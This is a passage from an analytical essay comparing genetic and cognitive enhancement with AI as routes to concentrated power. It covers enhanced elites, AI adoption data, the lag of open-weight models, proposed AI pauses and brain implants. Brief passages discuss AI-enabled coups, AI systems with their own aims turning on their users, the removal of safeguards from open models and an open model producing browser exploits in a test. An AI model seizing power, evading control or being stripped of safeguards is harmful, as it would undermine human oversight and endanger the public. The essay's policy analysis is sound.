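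This argument is uncomfortable because enhanced people wouldn't need to be cruel or greedy, only to do to us what most of us already think is right to do to others. Still, it supports the fear of a rich elite only indirectly. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* describes Wikler's case as an enhanced majority restricting the liberties of an unenhanced minority, but a rich elite would begin as a minority. It couldn't rearrange society by voting, though it might do so gradually through the banks, employers and software companies it owned.

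Douglas discusses a version that doesn't require a majority. People generally think it acceptable to run democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand. By the same reasoning, if a group of "superenhanced" beings could cooperate in much more sophisticated ways than we can, perhaps they would have the right to replace our institutions with theirs, even if we couldn't take part in the new ones. Douglas counts this as a harm because it would expand what others could permissibly do to unenhanced people.

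*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* defends what it calls cognitive "normals" against Wikler's argument. It accepts that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict others in some cases, but denies that this would justify restricting normals. A simpler objection is that the enhanced people in Wikler's story cause the problem themselves. They make society too difficult for their neighbours, then cite the difficulty as a reason to govern them. A bank that rewrote its contracts so that customers couldn't understand them would have a duty to make them clearer, and would gain no right to manage its customers' money.

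Wikler could reply that we don't rebuild cities for people who find them confusing. But governments do make some adjustments for disabled people, and few would defend making a city more confusing if most of its residents could no longer live there safely. The larger the group that loses its independence, the harder it is to say that the problem lies with its members rather than with the city. This argument protects the unenhanced well while they are a majority, but much less if they become a small minority.

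Current practice also counts against an elite's claim to more authority. People with very high IQs don't get extra votes. Democracies require at most a basic level of competence and don't give people authority in proportion to their ability. An enhanced elite would have to persuade other people to abandon that principle, or be strong enough to ignore them.

People whose enhancement had supposedly made them morally better could make a similar claim. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that such people would seem to have some claim to extra representation in political decisions, and that a bogus science of moral enhancement could create unequal power even if real moral enhancement proved impossible. The same could happen with intelligence. Present polygenic scores predict IQ poorly, but a family that had paid for a child with a high score might still believe that the child was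 born to lead, and so might an admissions officer.

### Whether enhanced people would matter more

Wikler's argument is about who makes decisions, and it doesn't imply that an unenhanced person's life is worth less. Some philosophers have asked whether enhancement could also create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. A post-person would count for more in its own right, so its interests would take priority in a conflict with an ordinary person's.

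Buchanan doubts that enhancement could do this. In his view, personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be accountable in turn has the full status of a person, and reasoning better doesn't raise that status. An enhanced human would therefore have the same rights as anyone else.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar, 2012) compares moral status to a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences in skill within the intermediate class don't matter, but a big enough improvement moves a student up. Personhood might be like the intermediate class, with another level above it.

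One obstacle is that persons already seem to be inviolable, which leaves no obvious room for a higher moral status. Agar borrows a reply from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town, but it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number of ordinary humans.

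It's also very hard to say what a post-person would have that we lack. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if the higher status depended on a kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it and would already be a post-person. He instead offers indirect evidence from the levels of moral status we already know. Rocks have none, animals that can feel but aren't persons have some, and persons have more. Since increases in mental capacity have produced higher status before, he argues, they will probably do so again.

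Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, find this unconvincing. They say that rocks have no moral status at all, which leaves Agar with two examples instead of three. Those two don't form a series either, they argue, because animals matter for their ability to feel pleasure and pain, while persons have their status because they can reason. Mihailov and Dragomir add that moral progress has tended to extend full rights to more beings, as it did with women, children and disabled people, and hasn't created any higher rank.

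Their criticism seems right, and Agar's own account also limits the danger. He has to place all human ability above the minimum for personhood in a single level, since otherwise Einstein would already outrank the rest of us. A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points would leave an average person within that level. Only a much larger gain, such as the seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen hopes for, might move someone above it.

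Agar's argument about deference may matter more for politics. He argues that we should in principle trust the judgement of sincere, cognitively superior beings about moral status, just as a moderately good student of mathematics accepts a surprising result from a much better mathematician. But the mathematician gains nothing when the student agrees that 0.999… equals 1, whereas enhanced people would gain a great deal if others accepted that enhanced people's interests came first. People can also be sincere about a belief that suits them. An elite that believed it had a higher moral status could do harm in the name of that status, whether or not the belief was true, if it had enough power to act on it.

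### When each generation outdates the last

Sparrow (2019) argues in *Yesterday's Child* that genetic enhancements would go out of date within a few years, as phones do, whereas the two-class story usually treats enhancement as something a family has or lacks. Clinics would have to edit embryos to make large changes, so each person would get only one chance. If the technology improved quickly, children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030 but worse ones than those conceived in 2040, and everyone would eventually be "yesterday's child".

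In his 2015 paper, Sparrow estimates that people now spend 20 or 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others. With rapid progress in enhancement, that period might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Employers would prefer younger applicants, and older people would gradually lose access to important positions. The date of a person's enhancement would become a new source of social rank, alongside class, race and sex.

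All of this depends on how quickly enhancement improves. Sparrow assumes that it might improve about as fast as consumer electronics, and accepts that the problem would be tolerable if significant improvements took decades. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019), a reply to him, argues that they would. Researchers would have a great many genes to change, and would have to wait for edited children to grow up before they knew whether a change had worked. According to the reply, trade-offs would also make it hard to rank one cohort above another. For example, the edit that He Jiankui attempted in order to protect against HIV may increase susceptibility to West Nile virus.

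If Sparrow is right about how quickly enhancements would improve, his argument seems at first to weaken the case that they would create a hereditary elite. An heir's enhancements would be obsolete by the time he was 30, and genes that a grandfather bought would give his grandchildren little advantage. Sparrow himself says that his argument depends little on whether the edits are heritable.

But families don't have to rely on old genes. They can buy new ones for each child, and here his argument favours those who can keep paying. He observes that while the price of any given electronic feature usually falls, the price of the most advanced device stays about the same. If enhancement followed that pattern, ordinary parents would eventually get what the rich had ten years earlier, by which time the rich would be buying something better. The gap between two children born in the same year would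 be

gap = improvement per year × years of delay

Suppose enhancements improve by one IQ point a year and ordinary families get each version ten years late. A rich child would be 10 points ahead of a poorer classmate. Ordinary children born ten years later would match that rich child, but they would still be 10 points behind their own rich classmates. If enhancements improved by only a tenth of a point a year, the gap would be one point. Faster progress therefore means that each enhanced person is overtaken sooner, but it gives a larger advantage to families that can always afford the latest version, and they would pass on that advantage mainly by passing on their money.

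Older members of those families wouldn't necessarily lose power when their enhancements became outdated, either. A 50-year-old who owns a company can hire brilliant young people, even if their own outdated genes could hurt them as a job applicant. Enhanced newcomers could threaten established families only if many came from outside the elite and could turn their ability into wealth or votes.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who supports enhancement, accepts that it is "possible and perhaps likely" that only the rich will have access. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, he replies that this isn't inevitable, because societies can choose to distribute enhancements fairly, perhaps outside the market, and he mentions a proposal to tax enhancement. Sparrow doubts that public provision would be affordable, since a state would have to keep its whole population close to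 the latest version. That is a serious problem for implants and drugs, which adults might need to replace every few years. With embryo methods, the state would only have to offer each year's parents what the richest of them were buying. If it managed this, and most parents accepted, people of 20 might still outclass people of 40, but they wouldn't owe their advantage to their parents' money.

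## The case that AI would spread power more widely than enhancement

An AI company can offer a new model to a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old on the same day. Genetic enhancement would leave each person with the version available when they were conceived, which Sparrow expects to create rivalry between generations. AI avoids that rivalry, and people can use it without surgery, IVF or a twenty-year wait for children to grow up.

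The economics favour wide access too. Enhancing a million children would take a million procedures. An AI model is a computer file, so once a company has trained one, copying it costs almost nothing, and the company usually earns more by selling to everybody than by reserving it for the rich. A shop worker with a legal problem can use the same model as a millionaire. Genetic enhancement would help neither of them, and it might widen the gap between their grandchildren.

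### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI, meaning products that produce text, images or code, in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft bases the estimate on anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. The share rose to 18.8%, or roughly a billion people, in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. Microsoft calls richer countries the Global North and poorer ones the Global South.

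| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The absolute gap in AI use between North and South has widened in every period, but this is weaker evidence against the egalitarian case than it looks, because the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025, and about 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026.

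Income affects AI use most in poorer countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which used 2025 data, found that use drops sharply in countries where GDP per person is below $20,000, and that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI. Income explains much less of the difference in use among rich countries. In early 2026, about 44% of working-age people in Spain used AI, compared with 31% in the United States.

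Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people online, the gap in AI use is smaller, with roughly 31% using it in the North and 23% in the South. Language also matters, and newer models have helped without any effort from users. On one test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 to about 80% with GPT-4o. The share of Japanese people using AI grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to the models' better Japanese.

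These figures count a student who asked one question the same as an engineer who runs AI agents all day, so they probably understate how unequal the benefits are. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* warns that some countries are much better placed than others to benefit from AI once people can use it. It recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap, specialised "small AI" to their own languages and needs. Still, a billion people use AI, far more than use embryo selection, which reaches only some of the couples who have IVF.

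### Models that anyone can download

Most people use AI on a company's servers and on the company's terms. An open-weight model gives users more control. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they can modify such a model and even remove its safeguards. Nobody can take the model back from them, just as nobody can take back a genetic enhancement.

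This matters because open-weight models are months rather than years behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model did as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has varied without any obvious trend. It was 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B came out and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

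Other measurements are mostly in the same range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The lag is longer for hacking and defending computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched what closed models could do about half a year earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, on three simulated networks that the AI Security Institute built for testing. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5.

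These numbers may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Even ten months is short compared with the ten years ordinary families might wait for each new enhancement. But many people who can download a model can't run it themselves. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly fifty times as much as a 32-gigabyte laptop has. Most people will therefore pay someone else to run it.

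Customers can at least choose whom to pay, because many companies can host the same open model. If they dislike one host's prices or rules, they can move to another and keep the model. But they can't control the next version. If the few developers who publish leading models stopped doing so, everyone could keep the old ones, but those might be badly out of date within a year or two.

### Reasons to expect power to stay spread out

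80,000 Hours counts extreme concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems, but also gives several reasons it might not happen.

One reason AI might spread power more widely than enhancement is that it may turn out less powerful than people fear. No developer could build a runaway lead if there were a low limit on how persuasive AI can be, or on how much it can speed up AI research. This possibility is less reassuring now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though writing code quickly doesn't guarantee that each model will produce a much better successor.

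Existing institutions might also prevent a tiny group from using AI to take over. Voters, journalists, legislators and rich people all have some power today, and nearly all of them would lose it in a takeover, so they would fight it, provided they could tell it was happening. AI might help them by making government more transparent, or by gathering millions of people's preferences so that the public could decide more questions directly.

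A stranger reason is that AI might be untrustworthy. A would-be dictator who suspects that his AI systems have their own aims may not dare to use them in a coup, because they might turn on him next. But this protection is unreliable, because it would disappear if researchers solved the alignment problem.

Finally, more companies could afford to compete at the frontier if progress came mainly from inference scaling, which means improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one. Companies have traditionally improved AI through training, which requires enormous spending before a model can be used. But inference scaling could also make access to good answers less equal, since their quality would depend more on how much computing the customer could pay for.

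### Drago and Laine's plan

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies may stop investing in people once AI can do people's work. They propose to spread AI widely while making human workers more useful, under the slogan "avert, diffuse and democratise".

They prioritise preventing catastrophe because they expect one to lead to centralisation. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, the public might accept almost any controls. They cite Bostrom's thought experiment about a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, and officials send the police if software detects something suspicious. They also criticise a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global authority over the training of any model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below the size of GPT-2. Their own proposals include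 screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

One objection to pausing AI until enhanced humans grow up is that the pause would concentrate power. Drago and Laine think that creating the authority needed to pause AI is among the most likely ways to lose a free society. Supporters of a pause can answer that a treaty limiting a few huge data centres would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a surveillance camera.

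Drago and Laine would diffuse AI by building tools that leave part of the job to a person. Software can retrieve information, make plans or carry out instructions without one system doing all three. They want small businesses to be able to retrain models cheaply on their local knowledge, and people to have faster ways to direct AI, including augmented reality and brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery. They cite the personal computer as a precedent. Computers at first helped large companies and bureaucracies, and they argue that this would not have changed without the personal computer.

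They accept that this stage won't last, because AI could eventually do almost any job better than a person working with AI. They hope that by then many people will own AI systems and decide what those systems are for. A longer first stage would give more people time to acquire a stake in them.

It may be shorter than Drago and Laine hoped. They wrote that long independent tasks were among the things AI did worst, and that on the trend at the time, AI would need almost seven years to reach an 80% success rate on month-long software tasks. Agents have since spread very quickly. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Microsoft counted 83,000 proposed changes associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Yet the number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was still about 4% higher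 than a year before. That fits their hope that AI can make workers more valuable, but we can't infer from a year or two of rising employment what will happen when agents need much less supervision.

### When a few months is a long time

The formula for the gap between rich and poor children also works for the gap between closed and open models:

gap = improvement per month × months of delay

Enhancement could take a long time to spread, but it would probably improve slowly. AI spreads sooner and improves faster. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a lag of four months, that means the frontier has advanced by about 2 points a month.

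Suppose AI research then became four times as fast. If open developers still took four months to catch up, they would be 32 points behind, even though the lag in months would be the same. If they caught up in one month, the gap would stay at 8 points. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether followers speed up as much as leaders. Followers have the advantage of knowing what is possible, and they can use published models in their own research. Leaders have more chips and may have better unreleased models, which Raschka's comparison can't include.

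Whether the gap matters also depends on what people use AI for. Someone who wants to understand a tenancy agreement only needs a model that is good enough, even if a better one exists. But a candidate in an election, or a small country defending its networks, may lose to an opponent with a better model. The egalitarian case is therefore much stronger for welfare than for power, because people usually have to compete for power.

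Open models also create security risks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An open model that frees a small company from dependence on a large one could also help a criminal gang. The AI Security Institute treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, so a shorter one would be better for equality but worse for security. After a serious attack, governments might restrict open models, which would remove much of the case for AI as an equaliser. This is a good reason to take the first part of Drago and Laine's plan seriously.

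### Who can run a million copies

Copying a model is almost free, but running it costs money. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's price as $10 per million output tokens, so a person with $20 can buy about two million. A government with $2 billion could buy a hundred million times as many and use them all on one project.

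A rich buyer can run many copies of an AI model, but no amount of money buys extra copies of an enhanced child. A model that everyone can use may therefore leave people less equal than an enhancement that only some can buy, if a few buyers can run the model on a vast scale.

The chips are also concentrated. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

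Competition is one reason AI could spread power more widely. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and the two perform about equally well in tests by Kimi's developer, Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a given task, but it also describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. As long as open models keep catching up, no company can charge much for last year's abilities, though it can still charge a great deal for this year's or keep them to itself.

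Cheaper AI helps poorer users, but it doesn't change anyone's share. If the price halves, a person with $20 and a government with $2 billion can each buy twice as much as before, so the government can still buy a hundred million times more than the person. That gap may matter less because extra copies become less useful for many purposes. An AI lawyer could transform a poor tenant's chances in court, while a landlord who ran a thousand of them on the same case would gain little from the last 999. This would be less true of surveillance or hacking, where each additional copy can watch another person or attack another machine.

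Governments could also spread computing power directly by building public data centres and giving researchers, small firms and citizens time on them. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States and sharing the best AI capabilities widely when that is safe. When it isn't, several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, could have access so that no single group is far ahead.

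Public computing would be easier to provide than public enhancement in one respect, because a government could later give access to people it had left out, whereas a child whose parents missed a genetic enhancement can't receive it afterwards. But people would then rely on the government instead of a company, and 80,000 Hours concedes that measures against a corporate power grab can make a power grab by the government easier. A national data centre would do little for opposition parties if ministers could cut off their access before an election, so control over it would have to be divided among several institutions.

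## The case that AI will arrive before enhancement, or merge with it

Comparing how enhancement and AI would distribute power is only useful if society can choose between them, and some people think it can't. Enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, and many forecasters expect advanced AI sooner. Whoever controlled it could then decide whether to develop enhancement, and for whom. Other people expect to enhance themselves by connecting their brains to AI, which would merge the two technologies. In both cases, the distribution of power would depend mostly on who controlled the AI.

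### When the first enhanced researchers could start work

In the timing argument, the delay is the time needed to develop a method of strong enhancement plus the 15 to 25 years before a child conceived with it could do original research. Fifteen years is very optimistic, since even von Neumann was about 20 when he began making important contributions to mathematics.

For the first period, the estimate of five to ten years in the discussion beneath *HIA and X-risk part 2* is about as hopeful as any. Counting from the end of 2026 gives these dates:

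| Time to develop the method | Method ready | First enhanced people do research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2026 | 2041 to 2051 |
| 5 years | 2031 | 2046 to 2056 |
| 10 years | 2036 | 2051 to 2061 |

These dates are optimistic for enhancement because they leave out regulatory obstacles and slow uptake. The five-to-ten-year estimate also depends on at least $200 million of funding, fifty times the most that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's current round would provide. A critic in the same discussion offers a self-described wild guess that strong enhancement will take about 50 years, because the critic expects researchers to wait until one lightly modified generation has reached adulthood safely before they try larger changes in the next.

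The "None" row shows the most AI could do to help. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order in which AI's effects arrive matters a great deal and that we may be able to change it, and much faster medical research could come before the most dangerous systems. That might shorten the development of enhancement from ten years to two, but the children would still need to grow up.

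Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks we are a few years from "a country of geniuses in a data center", according to the introduction to his podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. If he is right, any enhanced children will still be in primary school or younger when such AI arrives.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) answered 2047.

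On those dates the two technologies would arrive at roughly the same time, if enhancement were funded and everything went well. But the panel's milestone is very demanding. An AI system could transform scientific research, or help someone seize power, years before it could outdo good professionals in every office job. The panel also answered before the summer of 2026, roughly when AI began to advance much faster, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The philosopher Toby Ord complains in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that people use the same words to forecast very different things, and Amodei's "geniuses" and the panel's professionals are an example. The two forecasts differ by less than the dates suggest, and the earlier milestone may be what matters for power.

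### How much time the proposed slowdowns would buy

Supporters of enhancement know that it would take time, so they also propose a pause on AI. By late 2026 a slowdown was no longer a fringe idea, but most proposals would delay AI for much less time than a child takes to grow up.

Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He does want to slow it down, and proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where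 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much these measures would slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to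 five months.

Those estimates are very uncertain, but even if they were too low by a factor of ten, the longest delay would be about four years. The shortest timeline in the table that includes any time for development is twenty years.

Lifland wants to go much further, with a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement with China and many years of slow progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries in the meantime. That would be one of the largest acts of international restraint in history, yet a child conceived in 2031 would be only about eight when the delay ended.

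Only an open-ended halt would reliably last long enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe systems. Such a halt might last decades, but it would have to survive several changes of government in Washington and probably at least one change of leader in Beijing.

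Someone would also have to decide when AI development could speed up again. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was ahead. A slowdown run by the leading companies could protect their lead, and one run by two governments would let those governments decide what AI everyone else could use.

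### Benson-Tilsen's reply

In his *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help, Benson-Tilsen concedes that the technology would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years. But he disagrees with people who are very confident that it will, by which he means those who put the probability above roughly 80%.

He thinks today's models got most of their abilities by absorbing what humans had already worked out and written down. He argues that humans learn from far fewer examples and are better at inventing useful new concepts, so rapid progress so far doesn't show that researchers have most of the ideas they need for AGI. He is also unimpressed that AI now speeds up AI research, because it mostly speeds up coding, and he thinks a lack of code never held back the most important research.

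His point about new concepts looks much weaker now, because AI systems have since settled famous problems in mathematics whose answers they couldn't have copied, since no human had written them down. His point about learning from few examples is stronger, because a model still trains on vastly more words than a child will ever hear. But a system might not need to learn as efficiently as a child to make enhanced researchers unnecessary.

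His other main reply doesn't require AGI to be far off. If there is a constant chance h each year that AGI arrives, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is

(1 − h)^t

Benson-Tilsen imagines a project that makes the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. It would help only if AGI would otherwise arrive in those ten years, so its value is the probability of that, (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50, where h is the yearly chance that AGI arrives. He calculates this for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. A yearly chance of 3% is closer to the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, since it makes AGI as likely as not by about 2049.

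| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of none in 20 years | Chance of none in 35 years | Risk avoided by safety in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 34% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 36% | 17% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 12% | 3% | 1 percentage point |

Even the figure in the bottom row isn't negligible when the risk is human extinction. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly make the world safe. If they had a one-in-five chance of doing so, the 5 points in the middle row would become 1. The calculation also treats the outcome as settled once AGI arrives, which is Benson-Tilsen's view but not everyone's.

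The table is a fair response to the claim that enhancement is pointless. It is much less useful for predicting who will hold power in 2045, because in two of its three rows advanced AI will probably arrive before any enhanced person has a job.

A reader of the forum post *Broad timelines* argues that most people should still plan for AI to arrive early, because near-term plans are easier to target when less will have changed, and because the risks are probably greater if AI comes soon. Benson-Tilsen would answer that thousands of people already work on that scenario and hardly anyone works on enhancement. He also notes that a pause accomplishes little unless people use the time. If enhancement is the only solution, making it arrive a year earlier is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. That seems right, so the case for enhancement depends heavily on whether governments agree to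 a long pause.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop his current work to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he doubts that adult methods would be faster. Geneticists can use data from billions of living people to learn which variants are associated with intelligence, while someone testing a new treatment on an adult brain might wait a year for one data point. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility that lets a child's brain adjust to a change, and animal tests are little use because no good measure of animal intelligence carries over to humans. He therefore expects a series of slow, expensive experiments, perhaps lasting decades.

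### Whether enhanced people would bring AI sooner

If a pause held until enhanced children grew up, some of them might want to work on AI. Benson-Tilsen considers what they would do by dividing research on making AI more capable into two rough kinds, with many cases in between.

"Red" research scales up ideas that already work, which requires huge training runs, a lot of money and many chips. "Blue" research, as in blue-sky research, looks for new ideas about how to build a mind. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that Red research is more likely to set off an explosion in AI's abilities at any given time, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

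Brilliant people would probably speed up Blue research more than Red research. A cleverer colleague might help a theorist who is stuck for an idea, but hiring a better theorist can't solve a company's electricity shortage. Very intelligent people may also be drawn to Blue research because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles, and they can do much of it alone. Red research would benefit less directly, though its high salaries would attract enhanced recruits. Red companies might also work faster for fear that enhanced people would replace them or shut them down.

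Regulators would find Blue research much harder to control, since it needs no detectable data centre and officials might struggle to say which ideas counted as AI research. So a pause would mostly stop Red research and leave Blue research, which enhanced people would accelerate most. If one of them found a way to build advanced AI with a hundredth of the chips, a treaty based on counting chips would stop working. Many more groups could then build advanced AI, which might spread power or might let a small group build it in secret.

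Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter researchers would see the danger and stop. He argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, and that people find it harder to deceive themselves about a danger they understand vividly. For example, anyone who understands infection will recoil from a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV, even though viruses are invisible.

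There is some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. A commenter who assumes an IQ of 145 for the sake of argument points out that millions of people are more intelligent than that, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concludes that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. Benson-Tilsen replies that this is probably his "most salient crux", the point most likely to change his mind. He also concedes that AI companies have kept attracting talented people despite years of public warnings. People far above 145 might behave differently, but there are too few of them to tell.

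The fear that enhanced people would hasten AI is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will arrive first. If AI arrives in 2032, no enhanced person will have sped it up. The fear matters if AI takes longer, which is also the only case in which enhanced children could help.

### What brain implants can do so far

Some people who expect AI to arrive first hope to merge with it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that humans had already begun to merge with machines, since phones and social media direct so much of what people do and feel. He thought a merge was probably the best outcome, because humans and a separate, more capable species would come into conflict. Elon Musk has long made a similar argument for Neuralink, the brain-implant company he founded in 2016.

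Neuralink has made progress, nearly all of it medical. Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's post, describes the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant picks up electrical signals from nearby neurons and sends them wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh can now send messages and play chess by moving a cursor with his thoughts. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that in another trial, Neuralink's software played a patient's imagined words aloud in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

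Both of these devices read from the brain. Raising someone's intelligence would probably also require writing to it, which is harder. Neuralink's attempt at writing to the brain, Blindsight, would send camera images to the visual cortex as electrical pulses, so that a blind person saw spots of light. According to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, Musk said in June 2025 that the first implants were six to twelve months away. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that he was still describing the first one as imminent on 3 December 2026.

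Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. It began as a research laboratory with no product, and hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Other start-ups also want to avoid surgery. Constantin (2026) reported in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Subsense wants customers to inhale nanoparticles through the nose and has recruited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an adviser.

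Moving a cursor by thought helps someone who can't use a mouse, but it gives a healthy person little that a mouse doesn't. Aleph, which is not a neutral judge because it is another ultrasound company, calculates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Benson-Tilsen guesses that large gains would take more than a million connections, roughly a thousand times as many. He thinks each tenfold increase could take several years of research.

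More electrodes wouldn't be enough, either. Neurons often adjust to each other, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* raises the concern that electrodes would leave out feedback the brain needs for learning. Nobody knows at present what a computer should write into a brain to make it think better. AI might eventually work this out, but then AI would have arrived before enhancement.

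Even an excellent implant might not let its owner keep up with AI for long. A comment on *We have to Upgrade* argues that AI research would keep improving the machine while the brain stayed much the same. Within weeks or months, the machine would do nearly all the thinking, and the combination would be "basically" an AI system. The person might still choose the goals, but would understand less and less of how the machine pursued them.

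### Who would control an implant

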